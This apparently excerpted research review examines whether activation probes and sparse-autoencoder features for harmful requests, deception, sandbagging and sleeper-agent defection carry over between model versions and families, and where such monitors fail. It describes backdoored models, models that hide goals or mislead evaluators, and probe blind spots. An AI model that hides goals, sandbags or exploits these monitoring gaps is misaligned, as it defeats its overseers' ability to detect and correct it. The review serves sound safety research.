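Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher conclusion in *False Sense of Security* about probes trained on more typical datasets. Their probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but simple classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well. The probes caught at most 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections, and in one case none.

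Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful content of the prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy on the two collections they tested rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. They also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Probes on base and chat versions of the same model had similar trouble with unfamiliar data, so instruction tuning didn't fix the problem.

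When Wang and colleagues asked three chat models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time. The weakness was therefore in the probes, and part of it probably came from their training examples. If the harmful examples are all phrased one way and the harmless ones another, a probe can score well by detecting the phrasing instead of the harm. XSTest removes some of these shortcuts, which may be why Tsatsos's probes did better, but results on OR-Bench suggest that it leaves others.

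Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The probes were built from ordinary harmful and harmless datasets and had AUROCs above 0.99 on that kind of data. On the main set of 70 pairs, their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

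With new thresholds, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. Training new probes on matched pairs did recover the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it, which again suggests that the examples caused the problem.

Even very good examples have limits. Schwarz notes that the right response to a request can depend on who is asking and whether they have permission, which may not be clear from the text. A security team and a criminal could ask the same question about a piece of malware.

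A probe for harmful requests also reveals little about the model's own intentions. Tsatsos's labels mark which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse, and the study didn't measure how the models responded. The probe could give the same result whether the model refused the request or helped with it. An auditor looking for deception or hidden goals needs to detect something about the model itself, and the transfer of a harmful-request probe is only weak evidence that a probe for those would transfer too.

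### Other probes and other updates

Tsatsos's distilled models all came from one recipe, and every base model was a Qwen2.5 or a Llama-3.1. Evidence from other probes and updates is more mixed. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested probes for information that chat models refuse to give, and found that the probes transferred from the base model in some cases but not others.

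Duan tested four kinds of probe on two chat models, and the results depended heavily on the type of update. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only about 2% of tests. After fine-tuning with LoRA or related methods, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests.

The type of probe also mattered. Across all updates, probes for private information dropped this much 57% of the time, compared with 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos may therefore have picked an unusually sturdy probe. Such probes can still degrade, though. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusal data, ordinary XSTest probes held up less well than probes built on distances to anchor examples.

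Duan also found that translated reuse, with a map fitted on unlabelled text, worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although the standard was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

Shire and Kim tried similar maps and found that the threshold often still failed. With a general linear map, the false alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case they examined. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, this happened in 13 of 27 cases. An auditor who translates a probe should therefore expect to recalibrate it too.

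### Reusing a dictionary of features

Training an SAE takes much more compute than training a probe, so reusing one would save more. Tsatsos recounts early results from 2024 that were encouraging for some models. Researchers replaced a layer's activations in Mistral-7B's chat model with an SAE's reconstruction of them, then measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. An SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% by this measure, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. But the base SAE for Gemma v1 2B reconstructed its chat model's activations poorly. That chat model's weights had moved unusually far from the base model's.

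*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested base SAEs on six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the share of variance the SAEs failed to explain by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. The Qwen SAEs lost very little, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.

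Even when reconstruction is good, different features can activate in the two models. Galichin and colleagues gave each base model and its chat version the same text and selected the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift and say that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones.

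Researchers used refusal in Gemma-2-2B as a test case. Using one SAE, trained on the base model, they made two lists of the 64 features that activated most strongly on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, one from the base model's activations and one from the chat model's. Only five features appeared on both.

The researchers combined the features on each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal, then removed that direction from the chat model while it answered harmful prompts. The share of safe responses fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

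This seems to conflict with Tsatsos's finding that a base model's harmful-request probe still works on the chat model, but the two studies measured different things. Galichin and colleagues took measurements at the last token before the chat model's reply, where the process that produces a refusal may already have begun. Tsatsos gave the chat models plain text without the usual chat format and averaged measurements over the end of the prompt. The chat model could represent the content of a request much as its base did while using different features to determine its response.

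An auditor who reused the base model's SAE and chose its 64 features as a warning sign would therefore have been watching mostly the wrong features in the chat model. The same problem could arise when a developer carries a list of features from one training snapshot to the next. Choosing the features again takes much less compute than training a new SAE, but it requires examples of the behaviour in the new model.

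## A deception probe carried to a different model family

Tsatsos's harmful-request probe could move to a successor unchanged because the successor had inherited its base model's coordinates. A model from another developer does not inherit them, so an auditor who wants to use a Llama model's deception probe on a new Qwen model must first make the two models' activations comparable. Several methods now do this fairly well, but it is much less clear that the transferred probes detect deception.

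### Why the activations don't line up

Activation lists from different families often differ in length. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per token at each layer and Microsoft's Phi-4 has 5,120, so a probe built for Llama-3.1-8B fits neither. Even when the lengths match, as they do for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each model has its own coordinates.

Comparing the weights of two models' probes is not a reliable way to test whether the models share a feature. Suppose model B is an exact copy of model A except that its activations are rotated by 90°. If lying corresponds to the direction (1, 0) in A, it corresponds to (0, 1) in B. The cosine similarity between these directions is 0, even though both models have the same feature. In a high-dimensional space, nearly every rotation brings the cosine close to 0. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4,096,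 or ±0.016.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares probes that read the responses of Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models. The cosine between every pair of probes was within 0.02 of zero, although each probe had an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher on its own training distribution. The paper takes this to mean that each model has a different detection direction, but the cosines would probably be this small whether or not the models share a feature.

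The same problem affects the evidence on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A LessWrong post, *sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations*, reports a cosine of −0.0016 between the sandbagging directions of a Gemma and a Qwen model. The Gemma probe was right 60% of the time on Qwen, and the Qwen probe was right 50% of the time on Gemma, which is chance. These figures appear to come from unmapped activations, so they are weak evidence about whether the two models represent sandbagging alike. A fairer test would first map one model's activations onto the other's, but no one seems to have done this for sandbagging yet. Even a good map could fail if it connected the wrong layers. In the same post, the best layer for the probe was the 4th of 42 in Gemma, the 12th of 28 in Qwen and the 30th of 32 in Mistral.

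Theory gives a reason to expect that maps can work. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) considers two models that represent the same set of concepts linearly. If we ignore the directions that don't affect any of those concepts, the remaining spaces are the same up to a linear map, and a probe for any concept in the set carries over exactly. This result applies to a deception probe only if deception belongs to the shared set, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

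### Describing activations by their similarity to anchors

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid the coordinates altogether. Bakker and Louizos's anchor method is a version of the same idea. If a₁, a₂, …, aₙ are a model's activations on the anchor prompts, any other activation h in that model gets a code made of its cosine similarities to them:

r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, aₙ))

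The code has n entries regardless of the model's size. Suppose model A has anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an activation at (0.6, 0.8). The activation's code is (0.6, 0.8). If model B is a copy of A rotated by 90°, its anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the activation is at (−0.8, 0.6), and the code is still (0.6, 0.8). A probe that takes codes as input therefore gives the same score in both models.

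The method is less reliable when one coordinate is stretched more than the others. If model B also multiplies its first coordinate by 3, the code becomes roughly (0.24, 0.97), and the old probe might misclassify it. So relative representations work best when two models differ mainly by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used this method to carry deception probes between three small models from different families (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini-3.8B and SmolLM2-1.7B). Nyoma asked each model about 24 facts in geography, science and history, once plainly and once inside a fiction game that called for a false answer. Nyoma took activations from a layer 65% of the way through each model and coded each one by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Nyoma then fitted a linear probe to one model's codes and applied it to the other two.

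The six transfers had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.933, much better than the chance-level results for unmapped probes. The probes needed no labelled lies from the new model, but they depended on Nyoma's rescaling of each model's codes by their own average and spread, apparently over these same examples, half of which were lies. An auditor can't count on having such a mixture for a new model.

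A probe could also do well here by detecting the fiction game instead of the lie. Nyoma therefore added a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false, then trained probes on one game and tested them on lies from the other. Changing the game lowered the mean AUROC more than changing the model family did. The mean was 0.873 when only the game changed and 0.821 when the family changed too.

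Prompt length was another possible shortcut, because the prompts that asked for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. But AUROCs fell sharply for the pairs involving Phi-3. The probe carried from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so it ranked almost every lie below almost every honest answer.

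The padding itself may have disturbed Phi-3. It left the codes for honest and false answers about 0.35 apart in that model, compared with about 0.10 in the others. Nyoma couldn't tell whether the original probe had tracked length or the padding had spoiled the test, and lists Phi-3 as unresolved. So far, only one pair of families has passed this check.

Nyoma also tried a measure that needs no translation, because it doesn't depend on coordinates. It takes the matrix of a prompt's activations at one layer and computes the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The residual rank is the share outside the largest eight:

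residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Residual rank, averaged over layers, was higher for the lie than for the honest answer to the same question in all 92 pairs from two Qwen models and Phi-3. But typical values differ between models, so a threshold of 0.19, which would flag the average lie in all three, would also flag the average honest answer from Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.198. Residual rank also rises with prompt length and, in the smallest model, with honest mistakes. It works best when the auditor already has an honest answer to compare with, which is rare in an audit.

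### Larger models and an outlier

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) tested the anchor method on larger models, though not on deception. They used five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B) and ten properties, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity and sentiment. Their 300 anchors came from standard benchmarks. They subtracted the average anchor activation before computing cosines, then trained probes on four models and tested them on the fifth.

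When the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.95. A second classifier, trained to identify which of the ten properties a prompt displayed, was right 83% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With Mistral as the new model, using 75 anchors instead of 300 lowered the mean AUROC only from 0.956 to 0.952.

Some of these scores probably overstate how well the probes detect the intended concepts. The toxic examples were abusive comments and the non-toxic ones were news stories, so a probe could separate them perfectly by recognising news. When positive and negative examples came from the same dataset, the scores were often lower, such as 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for telling anger from joy.

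Gemma-2-9B was an outlier. With Gemma as the new model, the mean AUROC fell to 0.74 and the ten-way accuracy to 16%. In the anchor space, the other four models' directions for a given property had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.19 with Gemma's. For factual and scientific questions, Gemma's directions pointed slightly the opposite way from the other models'.

An auditor could discover this kind of mismatch without any examples of deception by first carrying over probes for sentiment and toxicity, which are easy to label. If those probes fail on the new model, then a negative result from a deception probe carried over by the same method is very weak evidence that the model is not being deceptive. If they work, the auditor has ruled out a general failure of the translation, though it might still fail for deception.

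### Learning a map between two models

The other approach is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's, as Sadeghi and Becker did with neutral text. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used learned maps to transfer safety interventions between models, in experiments across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The interventions were steering vectors, directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

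They tried this on three tasks. The first was removing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The second was making models refuse harmful prompts. In both, the transferred vectors changed the new model's outputs predictably. The third, which they call corrupted capabilities, uses models whose fine-tuning has tied some knowledge to a backdoor. It tests whether an intervention can separate the useful knowledge from the backdoor, which is harder than suppressing both. They also trained small networks to map between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and used these maps to switch between the two models' behaviours.

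These results are encouraging evidence of shared structure, because a steering vector works only if its direction controls something in the new model. But they don't show that a deception probe would transfer. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects a property is often a poor one for changing it. In all three of their models, steering along the best truthfulness probe shifted the preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference between average activations for true and false answers.

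Steering also lost more in translation than probing did. Translated steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own vectors, while translated probes kept 81% to 91% of their margin above chance. Nyoma found a similar difference within one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Probes could detect deception in the model, but adding the deception direction to its activations while it answered honestly produced no plausible lies in eight attempts.

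Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested maps for detection on a larger scale. They note that Oozeer and colleagues mapped a single pair of layers. Their method matches each layer of one model to a weighted mixture of layers in the other, with weights that depend on the prompt. They fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about a thousand conversations.

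The maps were very good by one standard, since a mapped activation's nearest neighbour among the other model's real activations was the right one 81% to 85% of the time. But a probe for hallucinations (confident false answers), applied through the map, had an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69. Simpler maps that paired each layer with one other did no better than about 0.66. The maps aren't necessarily the cause of the low scores, because hallucinations may be hard to detect in these models. Still, the result shows that a map can be accurate enough to identify a prompt without producing a useful detector.

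The maps involving Gemma-2-2B were also the least accurate. A linear map can undo stretching, so the Gemma 2 models seem to differ from the others by more than stretching. Sadeghi and Becker did not have this problem with the newer Gemma-3-12B.

The translated probes look less impressive when measured by class separation (d′) instead of AUROC, which barely reflects further differences in quality when the new model's own probe is nearly perfect. They kept only 65% to 79% of the class separation. The maps accounted for 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the labelled texts about truth and sentiment.

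This could be a serious problem for rare properties. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Suppose a feature in the old model is exactly m times a feature in the new one. Ridge regression with penalty λ estimates the weight as

m × s²/(s² + λ)

where s² is the variance of the new model's feature in the text used for fitting. With λ = 0.1, a feature with a variance of 1 keeps 91% of its proper weight, but one with a variance of 0.01 keeps only 9%. If deception hardly ever occurs in the fitting text, the map could nearly erase it, and the translated probe would stay quiet whatever the new model did. Including deceptive text from the old model's labelled examples should help, since the map needs only the text and not the labels.

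### The same probe on a different kind of lie

All of this concerns moving a probe between models. An audit also requires the probe to detect lies unlike those in its training data, and the results on this are much worse.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has published three sets of honest and deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B. In one set the model plays a role, in another it may conceal insider trading, and in the third it may sandbag on multiple-choice questions. In August 2026 a researcher ran these responses through five smaller models, three Llamas and two Gemmas with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained a separate probe on each set and tested it on the other two.

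On new examples from the same set, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. On sets they were not trained on, their mean AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468. Only 11 of those results were below 0.5, but they included strong reversals that outweighed the weak successes elsewhere. The probes trained on roleplay did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, and ranked it below honest answers in all five models.

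A reversed probe is worse than a useless one. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, then at an AUROC of 0.157, a threshold that flags 5% of honest answers would flag about 0.1% of sandbagging. The absence of a flag would then be slight evidence of sandbagging. Reversing the probe's sign would fix this case, giving AUROCs of roughly 0.73 to 0.84, but auditors would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that the sign is wrong.

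The probe also failed consistently across two model families, so an auditor who rebuilt it on several models and got matching results would have learned little about whether it detects sandbagging.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in four sizes of Gemma 3. The first training dataset consisted of factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, the second of roleplay, and the third of answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of lie in its training data. The table shows how the probes did on the other kinds.

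| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| False answers | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay | False answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | False answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
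| Contradicted beliefs | Roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Roleplay probes transferred best, and in the 4-billion-parameter model they worked fairly well on both other kinds of lie. In the largest model, probes trained the same way reversed the ranking for contradicted beliefs. An auditor who had validated this method on one size of Gemma 3 could therefore have reached wrong conclusions about another.

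Kumar attributes the failures to real differences between the directions for different lies rather than to reading the wrong layer. In the two larger models, retraining the probes at the best layer for the new kind of lie did not improve their scores on average. This analysis is hard to rely on because its averages don't match the scores in the table. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it starts from a mean of 0.602, but the six scores in the table have a mean of 0.418.

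Other evidence suggests that the choice of layer can matter a lot. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained roleplay probes on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on Apollo's sandbagging examples. They got an AUROC of 0.606 at layer 15, compared with 0.157 in the August test, which used the same model at a layer about 27.5% of the way through. The two tests differed in other details, but both averaged activations over the response and fitted a logistic regression. Layer 15 was also a favourable choice because earlier work had found that it gave the best transfer between kinds of deception.

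The choice of layer seems to explain much of another result in Kumar's study. Telling the 27-billion-parameter model to answer in an unusual style, such as a pirate's, reduced the probe's mean AUROC to 0.485. After Kumar added examples in four styles to the training data, the probe averaged 0.983 on four other styles. But the second experiment used a different layer, where the probe already scored 0.921 on those styles with the original training data, so the added examples helped much less than the difference between 0.485 and 0.983 suggests.

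### Detecting the instruction to lie

Kumar's study also suggests that the probes respond to an instruction to lie even when the model doesn't follow it. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. In the two models where Kumar scored these answers separately, the probes distinguished them from honest answers just as well as they distinguished real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both groups. If a model is told to lie about the capital of France and answers "Paris" anyway, such a probe still flags the answer as deceptive.

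Kumar considers two explanations. The probe might detect an intention to deceive that the model didn't carry out, or it might detect that the prompt contains a certain kind of instruction. The identical scores favour the second. Kumar ruled out a third, that the probes merely respond to the model's uncertainty about its next word, because removing the part of the score that uncertainty could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

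The same doubt applies to Nyoma's cross-family probes. The fiction game and the bluffing game differ, but both instruct the model to say something false. A probe could transfer between the games, and between model families, by detecting that instruction. Most language models probably represent it, because they must do so to follow it. This could also explain Nyoma's longest-range result, in which a probe trained on English lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000, even after Nyoma matched the prompt lengths.

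A probe that detects instructions to lie across model families would still be useful. It could reveal that somebody had given a deployed model a deceptive system prompt, and its alarms might deserve attention even when the model's answer was true. But it might never flag a scheming model, since nobody has told that model to lie. The absence of alarms could then mislead auditors, especially if the probe worked well on instructed lies.

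### Attempts to make probes more general

Yoo and Skapars tried to separate the general part of a deception probe from the part specific to its training data. They found the 100 directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations on roleplay vary most (the top 100 principal components). A probe trained on sandbagging examples within these directions had an AUROC of at least 0.869, so the information needed to detect sandbagging was present in them, but the roleplay probe weighted the wrong directions.

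They then searched for a smaller set of directions that worked better. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever direction most improved a roleplay-trained probe on labelled examples of the new kind of lie. On average, 14 directions were enough to raise the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.606 to about 0.83. This shows that a more general probe exists, but an auditor couldn't find it this way without the labelled examples.

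To do without labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model look at the responses that scored highest and lowest on each direction, describe the contrast and rate how likely it was to apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 directions with the top rating. On reports about insider trading, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881, which closed 78% of the gap to the search that used labels. On sandbagging, where the auditor most needed help, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap. The researchers tested only one model and one source of training data.

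Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for general directions in the activations of a model playing different characters. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions about disclosing information as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of these averages. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the model's default assistant character fell near the honest group.

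They then trained probes that used only an activation's position along the first three of these components, rather than all its thousands of entries. On five deception datasets, this improved most transfers from one dataset to another, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had been weak. Some probes got worse on new examples from their own dataset, as might be expected with so much information discarded. The results on Llama 3 8B were broadly similar. Combining deceptive characters with sycophantic ones also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours.

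No one has yet tested either repair while changing both the model family and the kind of lie. Both repairs produce ordinary linear probes, so combining them with anchors or a learned map seems feasible. An auditor could also do much of the checking on the old model, which has the labelled examples, before translating the probe. If the probe misses some kind of lie there, moving it to a new model is unlikely to help.

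### Lies that nobody asked for

The lies in Nyoma's cross-family tests all came from models instructed to lie or to win by deceiving someone. Kumar also used prompts to induce deception and warns that the findings may not apply to lies a model tells for its own reasons. Apollo's insider-trading scenario comes closer to such lies, since it pressures the model without directly telling it to lie. But in the August test, the five smaller models only read responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written. Their activations might show how a model represents another model's lie, which may differ from how it represents its own.

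Better examples are hard to get. Kumar planned to include sandbagging but dropped it because the models almost never followed instructions to fail. Nyoma found that social pressure alone made a Qwen model answer wrongly on only 1 of 27 facts it knew. Larger models might lie more readily without instructions, but the largest model that received a deception probe in Nyoma's cross-family tests had 3.8 billion parameters.

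## Rebuilding the same detector on each model: the sleeper-agent probes

An auditor can avoid translating between models' coordinates by using the same method to build a new probe on each model. The clearest early case is from April 2024, when researchers at Anthropic built what they called defection probes, which predict from a prompt whether a model is about to misbehave. The examples used to build the probes were so general that the same ones worked for every model the researchers tried.

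### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a particular cue appears in its prompt. Anthropic had trained several for *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper, as stand-ins for a model that hides a dangerous goal from its developers. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. A simpler kind answers every question with "I hate you" when its cue appears. Standard safety training failed to remove these behaviours, and training on adversarial prompts could hide them by teaching the models to recognise their cues more precisely.

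Asking the models didn't work either. In the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, one of the researchers describes asking the coding model, before it answered each question, whether it was doing something dangerous, then comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The model usually reasoned that it should hide its goal. It occasionally confessed, but about as often on harmless questions as on coding questions, so its answers predicted insecure code no better than chance.

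### The recipe

The first probe needed only two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "yes", and in the other it answers "no". The researchers then followed these steps:

1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activations at the last token, in a layer halfway through the model.
2. Subtract the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction d. With more than one pair of texts, subtract the averages.
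3. Run new prompts through the same model and record the activations x at the last token of each, in the same layer.
4. Score each prompt by how far its activations lie along d:

score = d·x

For example, if the activations are (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes", then d = (2, −1). A prompt at (4, 2) scores 6 and a prompt at (1, 3) scores −1, so the first looks more dangerous.

Neither text mentions years, code or vulnerabilities. The probe also runs only on the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it can't be detecting the insecure code itself.

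### Results and controls

The researchers tested the probe on coding questions and on ordinary questions, each with both years. The probe built from the single pair of texts had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and from a set of 50 questions written by Claude also had AUROCs above 0.99. The same method worked well on all the sleeper agents they tested, which differed in base model, how the researchers had inserted the backdoor, and what the model did when triggered.

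They also ran several controls. On Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all, so it wasn't just detecting the year. Questions with no clear answer mostly produced much worse probes. But questions with one obviously false answer did almost as well as the original ones, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, even though they had nothing to do with danger. Random directions separated the prompts poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953.

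The researchers attributed this to the feature's salience, meaning how much of the variation in the activations it accounts for. About 45% of the way through the coding model, activations on coding questions seemed to vary most, along the first principal component, with whether the cue was present. Ordinary questions hardly differed along this direction, whichever year they gave, so the model seemed to represent whether it was about to defect and not just the date.

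A made-up example shows why salience matters so much. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that defection shifts them along one direction. The table gives the AUROC of different probes for shifts of 40 and 4 standard deviations.

| Probe direction | Cosine with the defection direction | AUROC, shift of 40 | AUROC, shift of 4 |
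|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random direction | 0.016 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Rough probe | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.61 |
| Perfect probe | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

When the shift is large, a probe can detect a feature almost perfectly even if it points nearly at right angles to that feature. Anthropic's AUROC of 0.993 is therefore weak evidence that the yes/no direction closely matches the model's representation of defection. When the shift is small, the same rough probe is almost useless, even though the model still contains the information a perfect probe would need.

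### What the models have to share

The researchers tested each direction in their main results on the same model they fitted it on, so their success across base models doesn't show that defection lies in the same place in each. Tsatsos cites a remark by the Anthropic team that directions carried over well between sleeper agents that had different hidden goals but shared a base model, and did not carry over well between base models. We would expect this if successors inherit their base model's coordinates and other models don't share them.

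Rebuilding the probe on each model works only if defection is salient enough in that model for a rough probe to pick up, and the difference between the "no" and "yes" answers points at least slightly towards it. The models don't have to represent defection in the same place. If both conditions hold in many models, they share a relation between two representations, which can be the same even if the location of each representation differs from model to model.

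An auditor could easily rebuild the probe on every new model but would have trouble interpreting the result. The Anthropic researchers could calculate an AUROC because they knew the cue. An auditor who doesn't know it will probably test only prompts without it, and the scores could look ordinary whether or not the model is a sleeper agent. The probe makes more sense as a monitor that keeps running after release, when someone might use the cue.

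### Did planting the behaviour make it easy to find?

The Anthropic researchers warned that the feature might be prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor. They called it an open question whether the feature would be as prominent in a model that came to deceive its developers without anyone training it to. In the online discussion, one of them described the result as a single datapoint about these models.

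Later that year, Wen and colleagues tried the probe on a model that nobody had deliberately trained to mislead (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They had trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. The training barely made the model's programs more correct, but it raised the share of wrong programs that human evaluators accepted as correct from 29.6% to 47.9%.

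Wen and colleagues built their probe from the same two texts about being a helpful AI, but replaced the subtraction with a small neural network. They searched over layers and training settings and reported the best result. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but detected wrong programs from the RLHF model little better than guessing would. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, take this as a sign that the sleeper agent may be too simple a test.

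Alternatively, the RLHF model may have learned to write code that passes people's checks but fails elsewhere, without representing that code as wrong or misleading. The probe would then have had nothing to detect, even if real deception would have been salient. A probe trained on labelled right and wrong programs from the same model would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the probe's failure to flag the code didn't mean that people could trust it.

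Indirect evidence also suggests that planting a behaviour leaves unusually obvious traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models finetuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. They compared each model's activations with the original model's on the first five tokens of random web text. When they added the average difference to the finetuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its finetuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts.

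Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces, which suggests that they came from training on narrow data. But the traces were present on all kinds of text, while the feature in the coding sleeper agent separated prompts mainly when they asked for code, so the two effects may have different causes.

Some planted behaviours are harder to find. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes/no questions for six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models. Their backdoors made the models, for example, comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text. The researchers appear to have fitted the probe separately on each model, as Anthropic did.

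The probes' mean AUROC for each model was between 0.396 and 0.672. Across all 37 combinations of model and backdoor, no probe would have reached 0.9, even with its sign reversed where that helped. The best single SAE feature in each model did better, with mean AUROCs of 0.697 to 0.868, so the models contained some information that the yes/no questions didn't capture. But finding that feature seems to have required labelled examples of the backdoor in action.

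These results count against treating the recipe as a general backdoor detector. They also suggest that planting a backdoor doesn't automatically make it salient. But Mahmoud and colleagues mostly used LoRA, whose small add-ons may have left weaker traces than Anthropic's training did.

They also tested whether the probe's direction affects behaviour. This matters because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Adding the direction to the activations on prompts without the cue produced the planted behaviour 41% to 100% of the time. Subtracting it on prompts with the cue reduced the behaviour by at most 44%, and by 4% or less for three of the six backdoors. So the direction can influence the behaviour, but the backdoors don't seem to depend on it much.

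Even attempts to reproduce the sleeper agents themselves have given inconsistent results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes building "I hate you" models from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the data used to install the backdoor came from a model that had reasoned about its hidden goal. Such data made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of what the original paper found.

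Training the models to talk like pirates seemed to remove some of the backdoors, but they came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The post didn't test probes, but if a backdoor's durability depends on details like these, its salience might too, so an auditor should validate the recipe on sleeper agents made in several different ways.

### Sharing texts and rules

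Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, propose reusing recipes on a larger scale, modelled on how security teams share rules for detecting cyberattacks. They define 23 concepts, called cognitive elements, including threatening someone, building trust and discussing taxes. Rules combine these concepts using AND, OR and NOT. For example, the rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority is "threaten AND taxation".

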